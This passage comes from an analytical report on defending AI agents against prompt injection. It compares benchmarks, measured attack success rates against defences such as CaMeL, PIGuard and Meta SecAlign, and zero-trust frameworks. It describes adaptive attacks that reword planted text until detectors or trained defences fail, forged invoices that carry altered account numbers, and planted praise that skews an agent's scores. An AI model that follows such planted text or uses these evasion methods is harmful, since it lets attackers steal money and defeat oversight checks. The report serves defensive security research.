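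In each case, the attacker's text sits somewhere the agent will read it, such as the body of an email. When the agent stops, ordinary code inspects the simulated applications to see whether money moved or a message left. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because text that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report three measures:

- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
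- *Utility under attack* is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- *Targeted attack success rate* is the share of test cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

An agent can have a low attack success rate because it tried to obey the injection and failed. This partly explains why the more capable models were easier to attack in 2024. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo can also run an attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to test whether the agent can do it.

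The standard attack tells the agent to perform the attacker's task before the user's. It succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best agents of 2024, and in 8% when a detector screened the text. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack, and they intended other researchers to add adaptive attacks. The standard text is now so well known that newer models have probably been trained on it. Li, Wen and colleagues therefore based the main results of AgentDyn on older models.

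### Newer benchmarks

AgentDyn adds tasks that need replanning and restricts where the attacker can write. In one AgentDojo case, the injection is in the main text of an honest person's website. AgentDyn puts it in an advertising banner, which an outsider could buy. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in data, succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn. Li, Wen and colleagues still consider their attacks weak against the latest models.

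*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) changes the attacker's goal. In its 90 cases, the attack alters or adds to calls that the user's task already requires. These goals are closer to the forged invoice than many AgentDojo goals are, because a plan can't exclude a tool that the task needs. However, the attacker plants the text once and cannot revise it.

These benchmarks have mostly extended AgentDojo rather than replaced it. *SecPO* (2026), which trains a model to resist injections, uses AgentDojo alongside AgentDyn and DTap, a collection of more than fifty simulated environments.

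### Twelve defences and a determined attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They assumed an attacker who knows how the defence is designed and has plenty of computing power. Their automated attacks repeatedly propose text, score its effect and use the most promising attempts to write the next ones.

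To test defences on AgentDojo, the researchers used a language model to rewrite the attack text. If the defence was a detector, the model also received its confidence score. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls. On a subset of the challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively beat every challenge.

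The table covers nine of the ten defences against prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off parts of the prompt with delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
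| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Scan text for injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Scans text for injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

With the benchmark's own attacks, the rate had been as low as 1% for the first two and 2% for Meta SecAlign. The tenth, Data Sentinel, also failed, on a different measure. RPO and Circuit Breakers, the remaining two defences, are meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers, and attacks on them succeeded at least 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues caution against ranking the defences by these figures, because they tested different defences on different benchmarks.

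None of the twelve defences was a label-based or plan-based design in the sense of FIDES or CaMeL. Spotlighting resembles labelling, but its marks are text inside the prompt that the model can ignore, and no harness tracks or checks them before a tool call. Nasr and colleagues, five of whom helped design CaMeL, cite it but did not test it. Their results therefore provide no evidence on whether such designs hold.

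The results do matter for any part of those designs that relies on a model to interpret hostile text. If a classifier can raise an integrity label, or a model can approve a doubtful call at the gate, an attacker can search for wording that gets the label raised or the call approved.

### Adaptive attacks on plans, labels and gates

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such designs in *AutoDojo* against a weaker attacker. This attacker doesn't know which defence is running and learns only how often each message succeeds. For six rounds per target, a language model studies the earlier attempts, guesses what is blocking them and writes a new message.

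In the table, "completed" is the percentage of tasks completed when there is no attack, "fixed" is the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack, and "adaptive" is the success rate of the newly written attacks. DataFilter uses a model to remove injected instructions. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive argument came from untrusted content.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: completed | Fixed | Adaptive | GPT-5.4-mini: completed | Fixed | Adaptive |
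|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 | 77.2 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| PIGuard | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 47.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| DataFilter | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 | 71.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| DRIFT | 49.1 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 50.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Progent | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 73.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| ROPE | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 66.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| CaMeL | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones with GPT-4o-mini. One successful attack was a bill with a new account number and contained nothing that looked like an instruction to an AI. The designs that restrict actions held up much better, because rewording a message does not change where an account number came from.

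CaMeL kept the attack success rate below 2% with all five models in the study, but agents using it completed only 26% to 53% of tasks, compared with 63% to 90% for undefended agents. With GPT-5.4-mini, seven attacks succeeded against CaMeL, all in the travel setting. These may include attacks that only change the wording of an answer, which Costa and colleagues left out of their count for FIDES.

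Progent did worse on AgentDyn. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 6.7% of the tasks and allowed 12.7% of the adaptive attacks. In the daily-life setting, the fixed attack succeeded 31% of the time. Li, Wen and colleagues measured an attack success rate of only 1.7% for Progent on the same benchmark with the larger GPT-4o. Progent uses a model to write and update its rules, so they give a weaker guarantee than rules written by hand.

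Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request left more for the agent to work out from the content it read. Ma and colleagues separate three kinds of request: those that state every detail, those that state the action but leave some values to be read, like the invoice task, and open ones such as "do everything on my to-do list". With PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17%, 31% and 54% of cases respectively. With Progent, most of the differences were small, but on DeepSeek-v4-Flash the rate was 21% for the most open requests and 3% to 4% for the others. AgentDojo has only four of these open requests, and the 21% represents five successes in 24 cases.

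Ma and colleagues are independent of CaMeL and Progent, but some of them helped design DRIFT, ROPE and PIGuard. Their figures also come from single runs, and a better-informed attacker could do more damage. There seems to be no published test in which an attacker with full knowledge of CaMeL's policies searches for gaps in them, and no comparable outside test of FIDES or ACE.

### How often do current models follow injections?

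Undefended models have become much better at resisting attacks, though unevenly. In the same tests, fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of cases and adaptive attacks in 1.8%. The corresponding rates were 6.9% and 8.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 22.6% and 16.5% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The adaptive rate can be lower because Ma and colleagues required new text every time, whereas a real attacker could reuse the old message when it worked better.

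These models are small and inexpensive, and the largest models may resist attacks better. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks in the test by Seip and colleagues, and in a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models.

An agent may appear to resist attacks partly because it doesn't act. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with the default instructions, but the agent often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. An agent that stops to ask is safer, but its score then doesn't show what it would do in a product that discourages questions.

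### A measured rate and a guarantee

Even a 1.8% success rate matters because an attacker can send many emails. If each email had an independent 1.8% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 would succeed is 1 − 0.982¹⁰⁰, or about 84%. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that resists one message will probably resist similar ones. Zero successes in the 720 attempts would not prove that the true rate is zero. If the attempts had been independent, that result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 0.4%.

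A guarantee by design doesn't depend on how many messages the attacker tries. In CaMeL, for example, no email can add a step to the plan, however persuasive it is. But the guarantee covers only the actions that the rules forbid, and it rests on several assumptions:

- The labels are correct. If a developer marks the inbox as trusted, FIDES will treat a forged account number as the company's own.
- The policies are complete. CaMeL's AgentDojo policy, for instance, lets an inflated amount through.
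- The interpreter and the rest of the harness are sound. Zhang and colleagues include in AGATE's trusted base its own code, settings and stored records. AGATE also relies on the host software to intercept calls, deliver genuine approvals and protect the policy files.
- The list of exit points is complete. A payment check does nothing about an image address that carries a secret.
- The request and the tools are honest. CaMeL trusts the text the user types, including anything pasted from a website, and assumes that every tool does what its documentation declares.

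ROPE's results show that its protection depends heavily on its policies. With GPT-4o-mini, it stopped every attack in the banking setting, but the fixed attack succeeded in 15% of Slack cases. Ma and colleagues describe ROPE and CaMeL as immune to rewording only if their policies are correct. When a policy fails, an engineer can find the missing rule and add it. There is no equivalent rule to fix when a model follows an attacker's sentence, and retraining the model on that sentence may not stop the next one.

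### Attacks on judgment

*Judgment integrity* fails when planted text changes an agent's conclusion. Qu and colleagues describe an example in which a paper contains text praising itself. Suppose the praise raises the agent's score for the paper from 5 to 8 out of 10.

Qu and colleagues also describe planted product reviews that lead a shopping agent to misjudge quality and buy the wrong item. The purchase is authorised, the shop is genuine and the price may be within the user's limit.

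Plan review doesn't help, because the plan is the same as for an honest paper: read, score, submit. The score is correctly labelled "untrusted" because the author wrote the paper, but the policy has to allow untrusted scores or the agent could never submit a review. The gate receives a whole number between 1 and 10. Restricting the quarantined model's output doesn't help either, because an 8 fits the required format as well as a 5.

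The agent has to read the untrusted text to do the task, as with the distorted summary of the invoices. Qu and colleagues credit CaMeL with full protection of instructions and data flow but none of judgment. Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues state explicitly that Agent-Sentry is not meant to stop attacks that change only the text the agent writes, for example by producing a false summary or putting a phishing link in an answer.

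The attack on Data Sentinel gives some idea of how easily planted text can change a model's conclusion. Data Sentinel tests incoming text by having a model repeat a secret word while ignoring that text, and treats the text as safe if the model repeats the word. Nasr and colleagues found text that passed this check and still made a second model do the wrong job, such as detecting spam when the user had asked whether a message was positive or negative. The second model did the attacker's job with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. In their example, the planted text redefined the task but kept the expected form of answer, which they think could be very hard to detect. The test used short classification tasks, so it doesn't show how much planted praise would change a paper's score.

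A filter can remove an explicit command such as "give this paper a 10", but it may miss praise that looks like ordinary writing. Training a model to ignore instructions in data has the same limitation, and adaptive attacks broke two defences that use such training, StruQ and Meta SecAlign. Qu and colleagues regard stronger protection as an open problem.

They also answer the objection that judgment integrity is too vague to be useful, arguing that it should be defined explicitly because current defences overlook it. But someone still has to decide what is relevant, as with a supplier's claim to have changed banks. For example, a sentence saying that an independent laboratory repeated the experiment should affect the score if it is true.

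Their condition is still useful as a test. A conference could take papers that people have already assessed, add praise to half of the copies and compare the agent's scores. This would measure the bias caused by the kinds of praise tested, but would not rule out bias from other kinds.

A designer can also reduce how much persuasive writing reaches the final decision. When an agent compares products, one model could extract the price, dimensions and warranty into fixed fields, and a program could rank the products by the user's criteria. The seller could still lie about the warranty, so the important fields need an independent source. No list of fields captures whether a paper's argument is good, so an agent's score for a paper is safer as advice to a human reviewer who also reads it than as the decision itself.

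### Comparing the costs

Ma and colleagues ran every defence on the same 57 tasks, so the defences' completion rates can be compared fairly. With GPT-5.4-mini, Progent lowered the rate by about 4 percentage points, ROPE by 11, CaMeL by 25, DRIFT by 26 and PIGuard by 30. One task is worth nearly 2 points, so the gap between CaMeL and DRIFT is too small to matter, but the one between CaMeL and Progent is large. PIGuard lowered the rate most because it also deleted harmless text that the agent needed.

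Failed tasks also increase the number of tokens used per completed task. Even if an attempt with CaMeL used as many tokens as an undefended attempt, each completed task would take about 1.5 times as many tokens (77.2 ÷ 52.6).

Published figures for tokens and delay are much harder to compare. Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, who designed Agent-Sentry, argue that CaMeL, FIDES and DRIFT are slower than their system because they use language models more, and that Progent is about as fast as Agent-Sentry. That ranking is plausible but not independent. Uchibeke's 53 milliseconds is for one rule check, SA-CUA uses 4.2 to 7.5 times as many tokens over a whole task on a screen, and ACE's figures are in cents per request. These figures can't be converted into one another without knowing the model, its price and the length of the task.

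Attack success rates have the same problem even when they all carry the name AgentDojo:

- The original version has 629 cases. *SecOPD* (2026) uses a later one with 949, and all the additions are in the office workspace setting.
- Nasr and colleagues used 80 cases and left out banking, which they considered less realistic. Ma and colleagues used 389 and left out the workspace setting, where their agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's.
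- *Render Before Reading* counts a strict success only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal with the right arguments. Its relaxed measure also counts failed attempts.
- Debenedetti and colleagues count a task as completed under attack only if there were no harmful side effects. *SecOPD* can count the user's task and the attacker's as both successful in the same run.

A company choosing a defence for the invoice agent would learn more from a small test with its own model and real policies than from these percentages. The test should include altered bank details and inflated amounts, let the testers revise their messages after each failure, and record the tokens and time used for each correctly paid invoice.

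## What do published frameworks require, and what do they leave to the designer?

A company building the invoice agent has to decide who labels an email, what an approval covers and what happens when a check fails. Frameworks from governments, industry groups and AI companies largely agree that an agent should have its own identity, the least access it needs and human approval for serious actions. They give much less detail about how to treat the text an agent reads.

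### The main documents

NIST published *Zero Trust Architecture* in 2020, before companies used agents built on language models. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a NIST project on applying existing identity standards to agents. They ask the public for answers to open questions, including how zero trust applies to agents and how to grant least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The draft sets no rules. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the draft, counts more than 600 formal responses. He is due to discuss the next steps in November 2026.

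*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, May 2026), written by six security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice would let the agent prepare payments but not make them. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026) warns security leaders against simply refusing requests to use agents, because employees then connect agents in secret and nobody monitors them. Clinton is Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, so his employer benefits from wider adoption.

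In *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes four levels of autonomy named after jobs. An "Intern" agent only observes and reports. A "Junior" agent recommends actions and carries them out after a person approves. A "Senior" agent acts and then notifies people, and a "Principal" agent works alone within an approved area. The article introduces a fuller specification on GitHub.

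Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) announced a guide with three tiers of controls and an eight-phase workflow. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the guide, *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, the free PDF contains only 8 of the guide's 34 pages, covering the introduction, the principles, Part I and the opening of Part II. The tiers and the workflow come later, and the fullest public description of them is *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) by Pomerium, a security vendor.

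Accounts of the guide differ on the names of its tiers. Anthropic's announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, while the vendors Pomerium and Sprinto call them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. "Advanced" is the middle tier in the announcement but the top tier in the vendors' accounts. The vendors' names are probably the guide's own, since Pomerium quotes a sentence from the guide that uses them.

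The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published its list of the ten main risks for agentic applications in December 2025. It also promotes *least agency*, an extension of least privilege. Least privilege limits what an agent may access, and least agency also limits what each of its tools may do, how often and where. Under this rule, an agent that summarises email would have no tool for sending or deleting it.

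### The same questions for each framework

The table cites NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance by section number, the six agencies by page number and Pomerium by topic. The Cloud Security Alliance column covers only the article. "Not described" in the last column means that Pomerium does not mention the point, although Anthropic's full guide may. The table does not include OWASP's list or the general guidance from Microsoft and Google, so it is not evidence of gaps in those documents.

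| Question | Rose and colleagues (NIST) | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Cloud Security Alliance | Pomerium on Anthropic's guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who labels content by origin? | Not specified | Not specified; the model should consider each source's trust level (p. 14) | Not specified; the company tracks where data came from (3.3) | Not described; delimiters mark untrusted text (input controls) |
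| How do labels combine? | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not described |
| Who reviews the whole plan? | Not specified | Not specified; a second agent checks new tasks (p. 20) | Not specified | Not described |
| What voids an approval? | A time-out, the end of the workflow or a security alert ends the session (3.3) | Not specified; the system rechecks permissions at each request (p. 23) | Not specified | Temporary access expires when the work is done (privilege scoping) |
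| Which exits need a gate? | Requests for the company's resources (3.4.1) | Every point where information enters or leaves (p. 15) | Not specified; the company lists permitted resources and actions (3.4) | Outputs, to prevent data loss (output filtering) |
| Who or what decides? | A policy engine, using fixed criteria or a score (3.3.1) | A central policy decision point (p. 23), and a person for high-impact actions (p. 22) | Written policy (3.4), and a person at some levels of autonomy (4.1) | An access policy (permission models), and a person for high-risk actions (output filtering) |
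| What happens when a check fails? | Refusal or reduced access (3.3.1) | The agent stops and asks a person if the case is uncertain (p. 20) | A halt after repeated failures, or less autonomy (3.5) | Refusal by default (permission models) |

The first three rows are almost empty. The frameworks give more guidance on access, where there are decades of practice to build on, than on labels and plans.

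### Labels that only the model reads

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents consider how far they can trust a data source when making decisions. They also recommend arranging the prompt so that some instructions clearly take priority over others. Both leave the judgment to the model. If the harness writes "untrusted" above an email but checks nothing afterwards, the email's author can still try to get the model to ignore the label.

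Spotlighting has the same weakness. Adaptive attacks nearly always beat it, so a company should not count it as a strong defence just because Anthropic's guide, according to Pomerium, places it among the advanced input controls.

The Cloud Security Alliance requires companies to track the provenance of data as it passes through the agent. Provenance could support a real trust label, but the article doesn't connect it to any decision and leaves it out of all three sets of technology it suggests. The first, for example, checks the structure of inputs and searches for obvious personal data. A record of where an account number came from helps an investigator after a theft, but it prevents the theft only if the gate reads it before the payment.

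Booth and colleagues propose tracking the origins of prompts and data to support policy decisions about an agent's actions. But most of the standards they list are for identifying agents or managing their access. Next Generation Access Control comes closest to a labelling scheme, since its policies can depend on an object's attributes as well as a user's.

They also raise the question of how sensitive the result is when an agent combines data from several places, which the join rule doesn't fully answer. Suppose everyone in purchasing may read any single payment, but only finance may know the company's total monthly spending. A list of all of a month's payments reveals the total, but the join rule would still let purchasing read the list because purchasing may read each entry.

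The designer therefore needs a separate rule for collections of data. Without one, the agent can combine harmless pieces of data into a secret. But if the designer treats every collection as secret, the employee may not be able to read the summary of the invoices the agent has just paid.

### Approvals and stale permissions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against checking permissions only when a system starts, because an attacker can exploit a "stale 'allow' decision" long after circumstances have changed. In their example, a customer support agent uses a third-party scheduling component that received broad access at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can manage customers' accounts and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds, because the support agent still relies on stored permissions. The agencies recommend making a new access decision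 for each request.

A fresh permission check catches a permission that is out of date, but it doesn't detect that an attacker has changed what the agent is trying to do. It stops the forged payment only if it also examines the account number or where that number came from.

The agencies are more precise about human approval:

- The designer or operator decides which actions need approval. The agent does not.
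- A high-impact action must wait until a person has approved it.
- A person reviews actions where a mistake would be costly, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records.
- The system holds any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

The first rule matters most for an agent that reads untrusted text. If the agent could decide that a payment was too routine to need approval, a planted email could persuade it to do so. The rules leave the designer to decide how much one approval covers, how long it lasts and which changes cancel it. An organisation could follow all four rules and still let an agent change the account number after the employee had approved the payment.

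The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Using several agents helps more if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three agents has a 10% chance of approving a malicious payment. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three approve it is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If they are copies of one model reading the same email, the chance could be close to 10%. The agencies don't specify how different the agents should be or whether they may all read the untrusted text.

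### Autonomy earned through good behaviour

The Cloud Security Alliance ties approval to the agent's record rather than to the action. A person approves everything a Junior agent does. After at least four weeks, the agent can become a Senior and act without prior approval if people have accepted more than 95% of its recommendations and it has passed several other tests. The Alliance's examples of Senior work include issuing customer refunds within set limits and reordering stock.

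In the article's one case study, a healthcare IT team started with an agent that could only read data and later let it recommend actions. People approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. This gradual approach gave the team time to learn what the agent did well, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that work also became faster.

A high acceptance rate is weak evidence that an agent will resist attacks. The rate may partly reflect the reviewers' habits and, more importantly, four weeks of handling only genuine invoices doesn't show how an agent would treat a forged one. The framework requires adversarial testing only before promotion to Principal. Promotion to Senior requires penetration testing, but the article doesn't specify whether this includes planted text.

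A company could instead grant autonomy for particular actions. A small payment to an account on record may be safe without approval from the agent's first day if the gate checks it properly. A payment to an account whose details arrived by email needs an independent check even if the agent has worked for a year without an incident. The framework's limits on transaction size and total impact would fit this approach.

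### Which requests count as exits?

NIST's model controls access to a company's own resources. Rose and colleagues require all business traffic to pass through an enforcement point and want resources to be unreachable by any other route. They don't discuss a request whose address carries a secret to an outsider. A designer who protects only the company's resources could miss the image request in EchoLeak, because the attacker's web server isn't one of them.

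The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for controls wherever information enters or leaves the system. That principle covers EchoLeak, but they don't list the ways information can leave. They also say a person should review outgoing network traffic, which is hard to apply literally. An agent that looks up 40 web pages would need 40 approvals, and the reviewer would soon stop reading the requests. The designer has to decide which destinations are safe enough for the agent to contact without review.

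### Fixed criteria or a score

Rose and colleagues describe two ways for a policy engine to reach a decision. The engine can require a request to meet every condition, which is the *criteria-based* method, or it can add up weighted evidence and allow the request if the total passes a threshold, which is the *score-based* method. They think a score that also includes recent history can adapt to changing conditions faster than fixed rules.

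A score can be dangerous when one fact should settle the matter. Suppose a company gives these weights to a payment request, with a threshold of 80 points:

| Evidence | Points available | Forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's identity | 40 | 40 |
| The state of its server | 30 | 30 |
| Its past behaviour | 20 | 20 |
| A trusted source for the account number | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 |

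The forged invoice passes because the agent's good credentials outweigh the attacker's account number. A criteria-based rule would reject it. The six agencies recommend reputation scores for agents, which could cause the same problem if a good reputation outweighed an untrusted value. A score is better suited to deciding when to investigate an agent or ask for a stronger login.

Under fixed criteria, one wrong or missing record blocks a legitimate request. Rose and colleagues expect that, during an adjustment period after installation, the system will refuse some requests it should allow.

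### Who authorises this particular action?

*Least agency* limits what a tool may do in general, but someone still has to authorise each use. *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*, a critique of Anthropic's guide, praises its treatment of identity, credentials and sandboxes but argues that the guide leaves the authorisation of each use unresolved. An agent can have a verified identity, run in a sandbox and use only approved tools, and still make a payment that its current task doesn't call for.

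The critique proposes a short-lived *execution grant* for each operation. The grant names the user, the agent, the task, the permitted action and the limits on its parameters. Software outside the agent checks the grant before carrying out the action. In one example, the grant permits an agent to run a validation tool on invoice 123 and nothing else. If the agent delegates part of the work, the second agent receives a narrower grant.

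The criticism is partly right. Pomerium reports that Anthropic's guide does include authorisation at every action, but only in the top tier. The six agencies recommend it without reserving it for the most mature organisations, which makes more sense for an agent that can move money. Pomerium also doesn't explain what evidence the check should consider. An execution grant would help if it restricted payments to accounts in the supplier register, but a grant that allowed any account would let the forged payment through.

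Microsoft's Agent Framework and Google Chrome's User Alignment Critic answer some of these questions, but they were designed for particular products, so other companies would have to adapt them.

### When a check fails

Deciding whether to refuse an action is harder when the gate lacks information. In uncertain cases, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that an agent stop and ask a person. They also recommend *graceful degradation*, in which the agent keeps some functions running after others fail. Both can apply to the invoice agent, which can leave one doubtful invoice unpaid and continue with the rest. It should stop all payments if the supplier register may be corrupt.

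The Cloud Security Alliance adds a *circuit breaker*, which halts an agent after repeated failures, and a switch that lets a person stop it in less than a second. The article doesn't give a failure limit for the breaker. A limit of five gives an attacker five chances to find wording that gets past the checks, while a limit of one lets anyone who can email the company stop its payments by sending a bad invoice. Counting failures separately for each sender reduces both problems, although an attacker with many addresses can get around it.

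The policy engine can also go offline, and Rose and colleagues warn that an attacker who blocks access to it can disrupt the whole organisation. They suggest running the enforcement components in a well-protected cloud service or keeping copies in several places. Letting actions through during an outage would keep the business running but give attackers a reason to cause outages.

### "Impossible, not tedious"

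According to jc-aiwiki, Anthropic's guide advises designers to judge a control by whether it makes an attack impossible or just tedious. Rate limits, unusual network ports and login codes sent by text message only slow an attacker down, so they work poorly against an automated attacker with "unlimited patience and near-zero per-attempt cost". The guide instead recommends controls that remove a capability, such as tying credentials to one piece of hardware or removing a network connection.

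*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critical review of the guide, calls the test its most useful idea but doubts that attackers have unlimited budgets, because running a model costs money. The answer depends on how much they stand to gain. Let *c* be the cost of one attempt, *p* its chance of success and *v* the value of a success. An attack is profitable on average when

*p* > *c*/*v*.

If a planted email costs one cent and a successful forgery earns $480, the attack breaks even at one success in 48,000 attempts. At a dollar per email, it breaks even at one in 480. This calculation leaves out the chance that failed attempts alert the company, but a filter would still need a very low failure rate to make the attack unprofitable, so the test is sound for cheap attacks with large rewards.

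Spotlighting, classifiers and human approval are among the guide's own recommendations, but they fail the test because they remove no capability. Human approval is still worth using for decisions that no record can settle. A gate that allows payments only to accounts on the supplier register passes, because it makes payment to any other account impossible, as long as the agent has no other way to pay and cannot edit the register.

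The result also depends on how the designer describes the attack. A limit of $2,000 a month would stop an attacker from stealing $10,000 in that month, but not from stealing $480. A company shouldn't reject a spending limit just because it seems inconvenient.

*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* also criticises the guide for naming no authors and giving no references, and points to two factual problems. The guide traces zero trust to a 1994 thesis on computational trust and then skips to NIST's 2020 publication, leaving out the Jericho Forum and Kindervag. It also describes a single 2027 deadline for all US federal agencies, but civilian agencies had initial targets for 2024, and the Department of Defense set 91 activities to complete by 2027.

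Neither mistake affects the security advice, which the review describes as competent. According to jc-aiwiki, the guide also refers to documents from NIST, OWASP and the US National Security Agency. The lack of references matters more for the tiers, because readers need to know what evidence supports a control before paying for it, and naming a general standard doesn't show this.

### Other choices left open

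The table lists further choices that the frameworks leave wholly or partly open, with the main danger on each side.

| Decision | One choice and its danger | Another choice and its danger |
|---|---|---|
| What to label | Whole sources: honest values become untrusted along with hostile ones | Single fields: a developer may mark an attacker's field as trusted |
| How to treat missing labels | As trusted: a forgotten tool lets an attack through | As untrusted: ordinary tasks stop until someone adds the labels |
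| When to fix the plan | Before reading: the agent cannot handle surprises | During the task: planted text can influence the next step |
| What a reviewing model may read | The untrusted text: the text may fool the reviewer too | Only the proposed action: the reviewer may miss a false value |
| What one approval covers | One exact action: people face many requests | A group of similar actions: one mistake authorises several thefts |
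| What cancels an approval | Only its expiry: the agent may act on outdated facts | Any change in the records: harmless edits cause new requests |
| What to save in memory | Anything useful: a planted claim returns next month | Only trusted facts: the agent forgets much of what it learned |

The right choice depends on the damage an error would cause. A company should usually accept the risk of delay for payments, but it can often accept the risk of an occasional wrong answer when summarizing public web pages.

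### Can a neutral framework be more specific?

Frameworks have good reason to leave such choices open. Rose and colleagues describe zero trust as a set of guiding principles rather than a single architecture, and they try to keep the tenets independent of any technology. They require a system to identify its users, for instance, but the designer can choose passwords, certificates or one-time codes. A standard that prescribed one of these in 2020 might already be out of date. A company with an old database also needs a different design from a company that keeps everything in the cloud.

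The argument is stronger for agents because the technology is changing quickly. Microsoft's label system is still experimental, and fixed plans prevent agents from finishing some useful tasks. OpenAI notes that many security frameworks and protocols are still being extended to suit agents. A government standard that required one company's label format or one kind of planner could lock organisations into a poor design.

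This defence covers the details of labels, the choice between a fixed plan and one that can change, the number of failures before a halt and the technology behind each gate. It doesn't explain why a framework should leave out the basic requirements. The six agencies' rule that designers, not agents, decide when to seek approval is precise, yet it works with any software. Four more rules could be equally neutral:

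1. The origin of a value affects what the agent may do with it, and software outside the model enforces this.
2. Combining trusted and untrusted content doesn't make the untrusted part trusted.
3. An approval applies only to the action the person saw, and it lapses if a fact it depended on changes.
4. If a required check is unavailable, the agent takes no irreversible action.

None of these rules requires a particular product, and a company could meet each in several ways. The rules would also be specific enough for an auditor to test, for example by changing an account number after approval and seeing whether the payment still goes through.

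NIST may eventually provide worked examples, since Booth and colleagues plan to produce a practice guide based on commercially available technology. Their questions cover injection, delegation and combined data. Their draft limits the first project to agents inside companies and excludes systems that only retrieve documents to help a model answer questions, which is close to how Copilot worked in the EchoLeak attack. If NIST keeps this scope, the guide could help with the invoice agent but leave out a type of system that researchers have shown to be vulnerable.
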